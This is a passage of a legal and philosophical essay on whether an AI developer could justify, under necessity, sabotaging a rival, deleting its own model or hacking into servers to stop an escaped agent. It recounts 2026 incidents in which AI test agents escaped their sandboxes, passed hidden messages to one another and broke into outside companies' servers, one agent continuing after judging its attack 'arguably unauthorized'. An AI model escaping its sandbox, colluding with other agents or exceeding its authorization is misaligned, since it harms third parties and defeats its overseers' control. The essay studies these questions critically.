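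Kant's exemption would hardly ever cover a developer, though neither he nor Ripstein considers such a case. If a company puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent, prison might well be more certain than the danger it fears, so the law can still deter the company. Ripstein extends the excuse to a parent who breaks the law to save a child, because the parent has a duty to act on the child's behalf, but a company has no comparable duty to act for humanity.

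Kant allowed force against a wrongful attacker, so even on his strict view, a developer could try to argue that its rival is such an attacker.

### Whether a rival developer is liable

These philosophers wrote about gunmen, drivers and soldiers, so applying their arguments to an AI company is an inference. McMahan holds that a person is liable if he is morally responsible for an objectively unjustified threat of harm, even if he doesn't want to harm anyone. Rodin's most useful example for the developer is Russian roulette. If someone forces you to play with one bullet in a gun with ten chambers, you may use lethal force to stop him, even though you would probably survive the game. A rival that knowingly trains a model with a 10 percent chance of killing everyone seems to impose the same odds on the whole world.

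The rival would compare itself to the driver in another of McMahan's examples. She maintains her car well and drives carefully, but a freak event sends it toward a pedestrian, who can survive only by blowing up the car. McMahan thinks she is liable because she chose to drive and so imposed a small risk. Rodin disagrees, at least if something like brake failure caused the accident. He argues that she had met all her obligations and that the pedestrian had no right against so small a risk.

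But the comparison works only if the risk from the rival's model is also small. We let people drive because each trip is very unlikely to kill anyone. Passing every standard safety test would not make it acceptable to train a model that still had a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. If the chance were one in a billion, the rival would have a good case. Its liability therefore depends heavily on the size of the risk, about which experts disagree widely.

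Moral philosophy gives little help with the cases in between. In *What does matter?*, Fried (2012) argues that principles drawn from trolley cases cannot deal with useful activities that put unidentified people at some risk, even though such activities cause nearly all the harm that isn't caused by crime. Training an AI model is one such activity.

Rodin treats a reasonable mistake about the facts as an excuse that may reduce a person's liability without removing it. A rival that sincerely but wrongly thinks its model is safe could therefore still be liable. The developer's beliefs cannot make the rival liable. The stranger in Spafford's example had good evidence that he was facing a murderer, but the woman kept her right. If the rival's model was harmless and the developer had misread a test, the developer wronged the rival, even if the mistake was reasonable.

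Russian roulette seems different. You may defend yourself without knowing whether the next chamber is loaded, even if it turns out to be empty. This is probably because the man with the gun has knowingly created the risk, while the woman with the broken-down car has done nothing. A rival company would be more like the man if it ignored its own alarming test results, and more like the woman if it merely resembled a dangerous company.

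For Rodin, liability rests on a contrast between attacker and defender, so what the defender did also matters. If I provoke a man with little self-control into attacking me so that I can kill him and plead self-defense, he isn't liable to be killed by me. A developer that trains models as dangerous as its rival's lacks that contrast, and if risky training makes the rival liable, the rival could use the same argument against the developer. The developer's motive matters too. A gangster who shoots an enemy, not knowing that the enemy was about to murder someone, cannot claim to have defended the victim. A company that sabotaged a competitor to win its customers, and stopped a disaster by accident, could not claim to have acted in defense either.

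When only property is at stake, Rodin reduces liability in proportion to the probability of the harm and to each side's responsibility. If my conduct has a 50 percent chance of wrongly costing you $1,000, I am liable to $500 of damage. In the earlier example of a possible $100 billion accident, sabotage reduced the expected harm by $1 billion. If the developer is only half responsible for the danger, perhaps because the rival copied its methods, the damage it is liable to falls to $500 million. The sabotage would destroy that same amount, so any further doubt would make it disproportionate.

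Rodin doesn't apply this discount to threats against life, because a dead person cannot collect compensation later. Taken literally, his view of Russian roulette would then expose AI researchers to lethal force, which is a strong reason not to apply the example to them. The man with the gun is threatening a particular person at that moment, and no one else can stop him. A training run is one step in a long chain of decisions by many people, and regulators, courts and the company's own staff can still interrupt it. Rodin himself thinks that when a customer threatens someone with a knife, the knife's maker is not normally liable to be killed.

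The people in a company also differ in how responsible they are. Rodin imagines a citizen who wants the mayor dead and votes for a sheriff who promises to kill the mayor, and he doubts that even this voter would be liable to be killed. An investor in the rival, or an electrician at its data center, has probably done much less. The directors who ordered the training are the most responsible, but staff and shareholders who had no say would also bear the cost of wrecked equipment.

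### Patients, customers and workers

The people who depend on the rival's computers are like the worker on the side track. A patient on a ventilator imposes no risk on anyone. A customer who pays for the rival's model helps fund it, but so remotely that she is hardly liable. Office workers who lose a week's wages in an outage have not forfeited their pay. A developer needs a lesser-evil justification to harm these people, even if the rival itself is liable.

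Turning a trolley may not be the right model for this harm, because the passer-by redirects an existing danger, while a developer that disables computers creates a new danger to the patients who need them. In a closer case from Thomson, villains will kill five people unless I kick a man named A, but A is standing next to B at the edge of a cliff, and the kick will knock B off. Kicking A would save four lives on balance, and A has only a weak claim not to be kicked, but Thomson thinks I may not do it because B has a strong claim not to be killed. The developer would do something similar if it damaged a rival's property and killed patients in the process, since the rival has only a fairly weak claim against the damage.

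Rodin also restricts which benefits count. He imagines a surgeon who speeds through town to get home by six, reasoning that if he kills a pedestrian he can use the organs to save a patient. The surgeon cannot count that benefit, because it would come from the harm he is trying to justify. If he were speeding so that his wife, also a surgeon, could perform a lifesaving operation, the patient's life would count.

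A developer might predict that deaths in hospitals would frighten governments into regulating AI. Under Rodin's principle, the developer could count in favor of the act only the benefits of stopping the dangerous model, not any new laws that would come about only because patients died.

### Acting on uncertain evidence

The passer-by knows that five people will die if he does nothing and one will die if he turns the trolley. A developer might know that patients will die but have only a forecast of the catastrophe. Under the expected-harm formula, reducing the chance of extinction by one in 4 million is enough to offset 2,000 deaths.

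Demanding a higher ratio hardly changes this. If the developer must save at least 100 people in expectation for every person it kills, it has to save 200,000. That requires reducing the risk of extinction by only one in 40,000, which is too small a change for anyone to detect.

A stricter test is whether the act makes the people it endangers safer on balance. Suppose the act will kill 2,000 of the million patients who depend on the affected equipment, and nobody knows which ones. Each patient then faces an added 0.2 percent risk of death. If the act lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point, every patient who could expect to be alive when the catastrophe happened is better off. If it lowers the chance by only 0.1 percentage points, the patients are worse off, even though the formula gives an expected 8 million lives saved.

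This seems to be the developer's best argument for endangering innocent people, because the developer could tell each patient that the act was a good bet for him too. The argument would not work for a patient who had only weeks to live and little to fear from a disaster next year. It still relies on the developer's own forecast, and a patient who thought the danger was lower might reasonably refuse the bet.

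Uncertainty affects damage to property differently. Rodin thinks self-defense is morally risky because people act quickly, on poor information and with their own interests at stake. When liability is doubtful and money could repair the harm, it may be better to wait and seek compensation afterwards. This is good advice for a developer that fears a $100 billion accident, provided the company responsible can pay. But a developer that fears extinction has a much better reason not to wait, because nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

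A developer may also have time to ask for consent. Thomson points out that if I can get a person's agreement in advance, I can do good without infringing anyone's claim. The developer could not ask a million patients in an afternoon, but over several months it could put the choice to the hospitals or to a government that represents the patients.

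## Whether a private company may decide, and plan on, necessity

Suppose a developer acts without asking anyone and turns out to be right about the danger, the odds and the harm to bystanders. Some people would still object that the decision was not the developer's to make.

Criminal law often refuses to treat a correct decision as justified if the wrong person made it. A prison officer who punishes a defendant before the court has passed sentence is a vigilante, even if the court later orders the same punishment. Police who search a house without a warrant generally can't defend the search by showing that a judge would have granted one. Thorburn (2008), in *Justifications, Powers, and Authority*, uses both examples to argue that the merits of an act are never enough to justify it in law.

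### Standing in for an official

On Thorburn's account, someone with the legal power to do so must decide that a normally criminal act is justified in that case. A court later reviews that decision instead of making it afresh. The power usually belongs to an official, or to someone with a special responsibility for others, such as a parent or a ship's captain. Ordinary citizens have it only when the decision can't wait and they can't reach an official. Thorburn thinks of them as the lowest rank of official, below the police constable. Feinberg's hiker would be deciding for the state, because there is no judge or policeman on the mountain.

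This explains several of the rules on necessity. The danger must be imminent and there must be no lawful alternative, because otherwise an official could decide. A citizen cannot overrule the legislature, because it ranks above him. Thorburn cites the case of an Indiana boy who took a handgun to school because he feared a gang he had left. He lost because he could have told his parents or the police, or asked to stay home.

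A developer with only two hours to act in the middle of the night might have the power to decide, but one with six months to spare would not, even if it reached the decision a good official would have reached. A court reviewing the overnight decision would be fairly generous, asking whether it was reasonable on the evidence available that night rather than whether it was right.

But the court would also ask how the developer reached its decision. Thorburn compares officials to trustees and company directors, who must not use their power over other people's affairs to benefit themselves. A developer that decides to wreck its main competitor's model has an obvious conflict of interest. It could reduce the conflict by leaving the decision to outside experts with no stake in the company, if it had already arranged for them to be on call.

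Thorburn's theory doesn't fit all of the law, because courts applying the Model Penal Code don't defer to the defendant's own weighing of the harms. It is better at explaining when a citizen may act than what happens at trial.

### The view that reasons are enough

On the opposing view, a justification depends on the reasons for and against the act, so anyone with good enough reasons can claim it. Thorburn attributes versions of this view to Fletcher and the legal philosopher John Gardner, who also require that the person acted for the right reasons. Robinson asks only whether the act prevented more harm than it caused.

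In *Justification under Authority*, Gardner (2010) accepts that a court must have the last word on who has a defense, and that courts sometimes defer to a decision someone made at the scene, as with arrests. But he thinks self-defense is different, and he denies that citizens who use these defenses are temporary officials.

Gardner seems right about self-defense. A woman fighting off an attacker isn't acting for the state, and she would have the same right if there were no state. Necessity is harder, because the hiker imposes a loss on somebody who has done nothing wrong. The cabin owner can fairly ask why the hiker's decision should bind him, and Thorburn at least has an answer.

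If reasons are enough to justify the act, a developer with time to call an official should usually still do so. The official might know something the developer doesn't, could hear the rival's side, and might be able to stop the model with less damage. But if the official would have ordered the same act, failing to call does not by itself make the act unjustified.

Gardner notes that the usual argument for following an authority is that people act better by following it than by relying on their own judgment. A developer probably understands its AI models better than any regulator does, and might argue that it should therefore rely on its own judgment. But the decision also depends on how much risk hospital patients should bear and whether a foreign government might mistake the sabotage for an attack, and the developer has no special knowledge of either.

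Even a developer with excellent reasons to act might lack the authority to change other people's rights and duties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes having this power from being justified in coercing people. For example, a developer could be justified in shutting down a server even if its owner's engineers had no duty to leave it off.

### A government that refuses, or is the danger

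The two views differ most when an official has read the developer's warning and decided to do nothing. On Thorburn's view, the developer can't act in the official's place, because the official has already decided. On the view that reasons are enough, the refusal is evidence that the developer may be wrong, but a mistaken refusal can't make a justified act unjustified. The second view is more plausible as morality but dangerous as a rule for companies. Because of the unilateralist's curse, a company that still wants to act after an informed official has refused should be especially suspicious of its own judgment.

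Sometimes the authorities exist but can't help. Thorburn mentions the case of Marijana Ruzic, who brought heroin into Toronto in 1994 because a man in Belgrade had threatened to harm her mother. She had not gone to the Belgrade police, whom she thought corrupt. A jury acquitted her on grounds of duress, and Canada's Supreme Court upheld the acquittal in 2001. A developer might argue that a regulator with no power to stop a dangerous model is like those police. The comparison is weak in a working democracy, where the legislature could give the regulator that power and may have chosen not to.

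A government could also be the source of the danger. It might be building the system itself, or order a developer to hand over a model that the developer thinks will kill everyone. A company can hardly act on the state's behalf against the state's own decision, but the state has several branches, and a court can overrule a ministry. If a developer shut its model down overnight because no judge could hear the case until morning, it could argue that it was standing in for the judge, though that argument would no longer hold once the court opened.

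Thorburn writes about law and leaves open what people may do morally. He contrasts his position with John Locke's. Locke thought people had a natural right to enforce justice before there were governments. He also held that when a government betrays its purpose, its power returns to the people, of whom a company is a very small part, and they may set up a new government.

The view that reasons are enough is most attractive here. Few would say that someone who sabotaged a railway to a Nazi death camp needed an official's approval. But the saboteur knew what the trains were carrying, while a developer acting against its government would probably have only a forecast of the harm it wanted to prevent.

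### The ticking bomb

A developer that takes the danger seriously will want to plan for it, perhaps by writing rules on which test results would lead it to break into another firm's servers and who would have to approve the break-in. Israel's Supreme Court has considered whether a security agency can base rules of this kind on the necessity defense.

The General Security Service questioned people suspected of planning attacks, and its directives allowed physical force as a last resort. Interrogators shook suspects violently, or tied them for hours to a low, tilted chair with a sack over the head and loud music playing. One man died after being shaken. Attacks were a real danger and killed 121 people between January 1996 and May 1998.

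The government's lawyers asked the judges to imagine a suspect who knows where a bomb is but won't say. The bomb will kill many people unless he talks. They argued that an interrogator who used force would be choosing the lesser evil and committing no crime, and that his superiors could therefore tell him in advance when he could use it.

In the Supreme Court of Israel's *Public Committee Against Torture v. Israel* (1999), President Aharon Barak assumed for the sake of argument that an interrogator on trial could plead necessity even if a bomb was weeks from exploding, because the act, not the danger, had to be imminent. But he added that the danger must be certain to materialize, a condition that an AI developer would find hard to meet.

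Barak rejected the second part because necessity concerns "an improvised reaction to an unpredictable event," he wrote, and so can't be a source of general rules. A defense spares one person from punishment after the fact, but it doesn't give an agency the power to infringe people's rights. In a state under the rule of law, that power has to come from a statute. He quoted the scholars Kremnitzer and Segev, who argued that there is time to set proper rules for a situation that is familiar and may recur.

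Justice Kedmi agreed that the directives were illegal but wanted to suspend the judgment for a year. In the meantime, interrogators could have used force in true ticking-bomb cases with the attorney general's explicit approval. None of the other eight judges joined him.

The ruling applies to a company only by analogy. A public agency needs legal authority to act, but a company may do whatever the law doesn't forbid, so a developer needs no statute to write rules for shutting down its own model. But a developer that breaks into other people's computers is in a weaker position than the security service, which at least had the job of preventing attacks. A written plan would also show that the company had foreseen the situation, and such foresight helped defeat Hsiung's defense in California.

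Barak told the security service to seek a statute, and developers could do the same. Thorburn points out that governments have long licensed private people to do public work and now hire companies to run prisons and fight wars. Congress could license certain companies to disable escaped AI agents on other people's servers, under conditions it chose, and the licensed companies would not need the necessity defense.

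### From improvisation to procedure

Barak had said that the attorney general could set guidelines on when he would not prosecute interrogators who claimed necessity. Elyakim Rubinstein, the attorney general, issued them less than two months later. In them, he told the service that he would consider how serious and concrete the danger was, whether there was an alternative, and who had approved the act. He also encouraged the service to write its own rules on consultation. The court upheld the guidelines in the *Abu Ghosh* case in 2017, according to the Israel Democracy Institute. The legal site Lawfare reported that Israel's parliament had still not passed a law authorizing physical methods.

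The Supreme Court of Israel considered the consultation rules a year later, in *Tbeish v. Attorney General* (2018). In September 2012 interrogators believed that Firas Tbeish knew where Hamas was hiding weapons and that he was concealing plans for an attack. They questioned him using "special means" whose nature is secret. Tbeish said they had beaten him, shaken him and forced him into painful positions, and the interrogators denied most of this. He told them about a large number of weapons. The attorney general approved a decision not to open a criminal investigation, and three judges unanimously upheld that decision.

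Nobody knew when an attack would take place. Justice Amit conceded that this was not a classic ticking bomb case, but Justice Elron thought the plan to use the weapons made the interrogators' act immediate enough. The judges' reasoning therefore went somewhat beyond the case of a bomb that is certain to explode.

Tbeish also argued that an interrogator who must consult his superiors under written rules isn't improvising. Elron answered that superiors can lawfully advise on a particular interrogation while it is happening, but can't give general permission in advance. He expected senior officers to restrain their subordinates, partly because the officers could face prosecution too. Justice Mintz added that an act can be immediate without being spontaneous, so there can be time to consult.

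Letting an interrogator call his superior is sensible, but the exception begins to work like a rule when an agency has a procedure for approving force and the chief prosecutor has listed what he will take into account. The government said that interrogators relied on necessity in only a "tiny percentage" of cases, but outsiders can't easily check this because the agency's rules are classified.

The Israeli law professor Miriam Gur-Arye examined this history in *Can the War against Terror Justify the Use of Force in Interrogations* (2004) and later, with Florian Jessberger, compared it with a German case. In 2002 Wolfgang Daschner, the deputy police chief of Frankfurt, ordered an officer to threaten a kidnapper with pain unless he revealed where he was holding an eleven-year-old boy. The kidnapper talked, but the boy was already dead. A court convicted Daschner but gave him only a warning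 and a suspended fine.

Israel kept its ban on torture but was willing to excuse the interrogator, while Germany convicted the policeman but barely punished him. Gur-Arye and Jessberger saw both approaches as attempts to uphold the ban while treating the individual fairly, but doubted that either could leave the ban intact. They suggested that courts should at least refuse to admit evidence obtained this way.

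A developer could adopt the consultation procedure without the advance permission, so that an engineer who discovers at night that an agent has escaped would know whom to call and what to record. But the Israeli officers were public officials who answered to the attorney general, while the engineer's calls would go no higher than the chief executive. On Thorburn's account, the call list should extend to a public official, and the company should decide for itself only if no official answers.

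### Breaking the law openly

In 2003 the law professor Oren Gross proposed a different way for governments to handle emergencies. He thought that stretching the law to permit extreme measures could damage it permanently. He argued that officials who believe they must break the law to protect the public should leave the law as it is, break it, and openly admit what they did. The public would then decide, directly or through its representatives, whether to punish them or approve the act.

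President Lincoln did something like this in 1861, when he enlarged the army without Congress's approval and told Congress once it met. Congress approved his orders that August. Daschner also fits the model fairly well, since he recorded his order in the police file.

Gross regards the official's uncertainty as an advantage, because someone who doesn't know whether the public will forgive him has a strong reason not to break the law unless he is convinced that he must. However, the unilateralist's curse applies here too, since the most convinced official may also be the most mistaken.

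His proposal is for public officials and would be hard to extend to companies. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. Shareholders can remove a chief executive, but they may have profited from the damage to a rival. The people harmed might also live in many countries, and approval by the U.S. Congress would mean little to a patient's family in Frankfurt.

A more serious problem is that the public must still be able to refuse to forgive the developer after the act. A developer whose AI could disable the world's chips might also be able to resist arrest or influence the vote on forgiveness. Even if it promised to accept arrest and the result of the vote, people would have to rely on its word.

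For smaller acts, a company could imitate some of what makes officials accountable. It could report itself to prosecutors the same day, preserve every record, pay for the damage without waiting for a lawsuit, and have the executives who approved the act resign. This would work reasonably well for a developer that had entered one server to stop its own agent, but much less well for a company that had secretly sabotaged a competitor, especially if it confessed only after the sabotage had succeeded.

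### Forgiveness after the fact

Governments and juries can forgive an act that no defense covers. Each way of doing so has limits that matter to a developer.

- **A decision not to prosecute.** This is what Tbeish's interrogators received. In the United States, a new administration can usually reverse such a decision until the time limit for charges runs out, which for most federal crimes is five years.
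- **An acquittal by sympathetic jurors.** It is final, but only for the government that brought the case. Federal and state prosecutors can each bring charges over the same act.
- **A light sentence.** Holmes received one, but judges don't always have the choice. The jurors who convicted Robert Latimer of killing his daughter recommended that he be eligible for parole after one year, and the law required ten.
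- **A pardon.** A president can pardon only federal crimes, and only after someone has committed them. Companies are eligible, it seems. In 2025 President Trump pardoned the firm behind the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, apparently the first pardon of a corporation.
- **A retroactive statute.** In 2008 Congress protected telephone companies from lawsuits over their help with warrantless surveillance after the September 11 attacks. But the government had asked for that help, whereas a developer acting alone would have no such request to show.

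A company that injures people in several countries avoids punishment only if all of them let it off. If five governments could prosecute it, and each independently had a 70 percent chance of letting it off, the chance that all five would is about 17 percent. The decisions wouldn't be fully independent, since one government's leniency might encourage another's, but one determined prosecutor would be enough to send the directors to prison.

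Success could also make forgiveness less likely. If the developer prevents the catastrophe completely, the public sees wrecked computers and perhaps dead patients, and has only the developer's word for what would have happened otherwise. The developer would have a much better case for mercy after a near miss that everyone could see. A developer that acts early, while the danger is still invisible, is therefore the least likely to be forgiven.

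The more reliably prosecutors forgive this kind of lawbreaking, the less the law deters it. If they let off the first company that sabotages a rival, the next will treat that decision as a precedent and may act on weaker evidence. Companies might also make friends in government in advance, so that leniency depended on connections rather than on the strength of their reasons. Rivals that expected such leniency would have grounds for the fear Critch described, that a competitor might attack them.

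Refusing all forgiveness would be harsh on someone who really had saved many people, and it might deter an engineer from trying to save lives. A better compromise would be to waive the punishment but take away the profit, much as Gur-Arye and Jessberger would let courts discard the evidence. If a developer wrecked a rival's model, its executives could avoid prison, but the company would have to compensate the rival and give up any income from customers it had gained. This would deter a company that wanted the customers, but would matter very little to one trying to prevent a catastrophe.

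## Four acts by an AI developer put to the test

A developer can't count on prosecutors or presidents to forgive it, so whether it has a defense matters a great deal. The table shows how each element of the necessity defense applies to the four hypothetical acts if an American prosecutor brings the charges and the developer sincerely fears a disaster.

| Element | Destroying its own model | Entering a server to stop its own agent | Sabotaging a rival | Disabling chips worldwide |
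|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imminent danger | Possible, if the model is escaping | Likely, while the agent is attacking | Usually fails | Almost always fails |
| No lawful alternative | Usually fails | Depends on who answers in time | Fails | Fails |
| No contrary choice by lawmakers | Usually met, but a judge may have ruled | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed, and many countries' laws apply |
| Greater harm avoided | Usually met | Usually met, if nothing vital shares the server | Uncertain | Possible only if extinction is at stake |
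| Reasonable belief | Strong, from its own tests | Strong, from its own records | Weak, because the rival holds the evidence | Weak |
| Not at fault | Doubtful | Doubtful, and fails in California | Disputed | Disputed |
| Duty to pay | Contract damages | Yes, for the owner's losses | Probably | More than it could pay |
| Likely result | Rarely needs the defense, but loses against a court order | Best chance of the four | Loses | Loses |

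The developer's case is strongest when it stops its own AI system, because it understands that system best and can stop it with little damage. But it also built the system, so its own fault in creating the danger becomes a serious problem for the defense.

### Destroying its own model

Deleting a model you own is normally legal. A developer that has promised customers a year's access would breach their contracts by deleting the model early and would owe them damages, but breach of contract is not normally a crime, so the developer would need no criminal defense. It would probably owe damages even if the deletion had saved everyone, because public necessity is a defense to tort claims, not contract claims. If customers had paid $300 million in advance, a company that truly expected a catastrophe would consider a refund cheap compared with letting it happen.

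Outsiders usually lose little, since most customers can switch to another company's model. The exception is someone whose safety depends on this particular model, such as a patient on equipment it helps run.

Defying a court order is much harder to justify than breaking a contract. In the United States, people generally have to obey a judge's order until a court lifts it, even if the order is wrong. In 1967 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the contempt convictions of Martin Luther King Jr. and other ministers who had marched in Birmingham, Alabama, in defiance of an order without first asking a court to lift it. A developer that ignored an order would face the same objection, because it could have filed an emergency motion. The harm counted against the developer would also include more than the value of a deleted file, since contempt law protects the power of courts to settle disputes.

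Much depends on what the order requires. People suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, for example, might ask a judge to order the company to preserve the research model mainly responsible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company quarantined that model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that make it work). Quarantine takes a model out of use without destroying the evidence, so an order to preserve a model should rarely conflict with safety. If a developer deleted the model anyway, prosecutors would suggest it was destroying evidence of its own carelessness.

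The real conflict arises when an order requires the developer to keep a dangerous model running or hand it over to someone else. For a necessity defense to have a chance, the developer would have to show that the model was about to escape or cause serious harm that night, that isolating it had failed or the order forbade it, and that no judge could hear an emergency motion in time. The developer would also have to destroy every copy, since deleting one of several would not prevent the harm. Even then, a California prosecutor could argue that the developer had substantially contributed to the emergency by building the model.

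### The break-ins of 2026

An escaped AI agent is no longer a purely hypothetical danger. In the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents had to exploit software flaws to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI ran them on isolated virtual computers and meant them to work separately. Some agents found a way to use a tool for installing software to leave messages for one another and reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed signs of both in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security incident on July 5 did not grasp the significance of those signs.

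On July 10 an agent found Hugging Face login credentials exposed online. By July 12 the agents had administrator access to several groups of the company's servers. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on, while others refused to take part.

Sources disagree about how OpenAI found out about the attack. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, reports that OpenAI said it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. OpenAI gives a different sequence, in which its own monitoring raised an alert on July 19, its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and it then notified Hugging Face. On either account, OpenAI discovered its role about a week after the worst of the intrusion. A developer can't claim that it had to act at once against an attack it didn't know about.

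OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found that Claude models had broken into three organizations since April. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but a mistake had left the test machines connected. One model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. Another scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

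Both developers could stop their agents without breaking into anyone's servers. OpenAI began shutting down the test runs on its own computers, and Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests and found that none of its models had copied itself elsewhere. The necessity defense would matter only if an agent kept running on someone else's machine after the developer had shut down every system under its own control. OpenAI's agents came fairly close to that situation, since they ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face servers.

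### Lawsuits over the agents

On September 29, 2026, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the break-in. LASST argues that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The suit relies on California's computer-crime law, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer system or causes someone else to (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). LASST wants court orders rather than damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit."

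California Civil Code section 1714.46, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the plaintiff's harm. OpenAI therefore couldn't defend itself against such a claim by saying that its agents, not the company, did the hacking. The section leaves other defenses open, so a developer could still plead necessity or offer evidence about causation and foreseeability. It covers only claims by a plaintiff for harm, so it would not directly help a prosecutor in a criminal trial.

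LASST asks the court to forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing any computer without authorization, directly or through its agents. The request, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, has no exception for emergencies. If a judge granted it as worded, an OpenAI engineer who accessed a stranger's server without authorization to stop an escaped agent could put the company in contempt of court, in addition to breaking hacking laws.

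California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a separate suit on November 16, accusing OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its testing. According to Stanciuc, the state says in its complaint that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. The company replies that the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab faces. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, Johnson (2026) quotes the state's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Department of Justice also objects to making the public pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

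These are allegations, but they show how a prosecutor could attack a later plea of necessity. After the summer of 2026, leading developers will find it hard to claim that an escape surprised them.

### Going in after the agent

The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) writes that a person who knowingly exploited a flaw to enter another organization's systems would be committing a crime, but that the question is harder when an AI agent does it. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) raise the same question about the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Act requires intent, and Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that, according to law firms, no court has decided how to find intent when an AI program breaks in without human direction. An agent's attack might therefore be nobody's crime, but an engineer who deliberately broke into the same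 system to shut the agent down would need a defense.

American computer-crime law has no general exception for private counter-intrusion, or "hacking back." *Cyber Offense* (Raghavan, Engelking and Tang, 2026) explains that a company has wide latitude on its own network but risks criminal and civil liability outside it. A 2015 federal law on sharing information about cyber threats lets companies monitor and defend their own systems but excludes operations against an attacker's systems. A company that used one AI agent to chase another would still be responsible for unauthorized access. Aspen Digital's *So You Want to Hack Back* also describes a blanket ban as the prevailing view.

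*The Rhetoric of Opposition to Self-Help*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, disputes this. It argues that self-defense and defense of property may apply to computer crimes even though the statute doesn't mention them, because judges generally recognized these defenses when they made the criminal law themselves. This argument is fair for an attacker's computer, but it helps less with a server whose owner is another victim. The developer would still need the necessity defense, and the U.S. Supreme Court has left it uncertain whether that defense is available in federal cases.

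The failed bills to legalize hacking back also have little bearing here. Stener's *Delegating Hacking Back* lists the concerns about them as attribution, foreign policy and immunity. Attribution means working out who is behind an attack, and victims often get it wrong. A developer that recognizes its own agent from its own records mostly avoids this problem. The bills also dealt with victims pursuing criminals, whereas here a company is trying to contain something it released.

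Bystanders are still at risk. Raghavan and colleagues warn that acting against one virtual machine can affect other customers on the same hardware.

### Asking the owner or a judge

The simplest lawful step is to ask the server's owner for permission. The federal hacking statute prohibits access without authorization, so the owner's permission removes most of the legal problem. Cloud companies could agree in advance to let a developer disable its own escaped agents, provided their customers accepted this in their contracts.

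If the owner refuses, the developer can go to court. Companies already do this against criminal networks. In 2013 Microsoft worked with the FBI and used a civil seizure warrant to disrupt a network of infected computers that criminals had used to steal more than $500 million from financial institutions. In 2020 it got an emergency court order against another criminal group and disabled the internet addresses of the servers that controlled the group's malware. In 2026 Google took down, with court authorization, dozens of web domains belonging to the operators of a large proxy network, which disguises where internet traffic comes from.

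A developer's request would be less familiar to a court. Microsoft based its 2020 case on the criminals' violations of copyright, trademark, privacy and tort law, whereas the developer would be asking for an order affecting an innocent company's machine because of the developer's own mistake. But a judge would probably be more willing to approve a narrow, supervised shutdown than to forgive a secret one afterwards.

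The main difficulty is acting quickly enough. According to LASST's complaint, OpenAI's agents went from one foothold at Hugging Face to control of several groups of servers in under 13 hours. A developer could save time by drafting the court papers in advance and keeping a list of emergency contacts at hosting companies. This preparation would show that the developer meant to use lawful means, whereas Hsiung's planning counted against him because he had planned to trespass.

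### When nobody answers in time

Sometimes the developer won't be able to reach the owner. Anthropic sent its notices on July 27 and was still trying to contact one of the three organizations when it published its account on July 30. The delay didn't create an emergency because the agents had already stopped, but it could have if one of them had still been attacking other companies.

Suppose an escaped agent is doing $2 million of damage an hour to outside companies and the earliest a judge can act is in six hours. Shutting down the server would cost its owner and other customers $300,000. If the shutdown has a 90 percent chance of stopping the agent, acting now avoids $10.8 million of expected damage, which is 36 times the cost. The weighing would be easy, but the developer would need several other facts:

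- It has shut down everything it controls, and the agent is still running.
- It has tried the owner, the hosting company, the police and the courts, and none of them can act in time.
- It has good evidence that the agent is on this server and that stopping it there will end the damage.
- It knows enough about the server to be confident that nobody's safety depends on it.
- It does only what is needed to stop the agent, records every step and tells the owner immediately.

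The outcome would then probably depend on whether the developer was at fault for the escape. A careless developer could keep its defense under the Model Penal Code but not in California. The same engineer could therefore have a much better chance in a state that follows the Code than in California, for reasons largely unrelated to what she did that night.

Better monitoring might also have prevented the emergency. OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Under its new rules, staff should pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alerts are false. A prosecutor would ask whether a developer pleading necessity had such a system and, if not, why not.

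The developer would still owe the owner the $300,000, and possibly much more to the companies its agent attacked. It might claim public necessity, but like the ferryman who overloaded his barge, it would have created the danger itself.

### Sabotaging a rival

A developer that sabotages a rival has to explain why it didn't warn the rival first, since competitors sometimes listen. OpenAI disclosed its break-in on July 21, 2026. Anthropic began its review two days later and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, after finding signs that Claude might have reached the internet. Stopping tests is a much smaller sacrifice than abandoning a major training run, so this doesn't prove that a rival would give up its most valuable project. But it makes it hard for a developer that never tried a warning to claim that one would have been useless.

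The developer also needs evidence that the rival normally keeps private. If the developer broke into the rival's systems to look for it, it was committing a crime before it knew there was an emergency. If one of the rival's engineers brought the developer alarming test results, either the developer or the engineer could take them to a judge or a regulator. Evidence that could persuade a jury could usually have persuaded an official.

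To repair the defense, one would have to assume all of the following:

1. The rival's training run will produce a system that escapes and causes a catastrophe by morning.
2. The rival knows this and refuses to stop.
3. No official or judge can act before then.
4. Stopping this run will end the danger, because nobody else is close to building a similar system.
5. The sabotage won't hurt anyone who depends on the rival's computers.
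6. The developer did little to create the danger.

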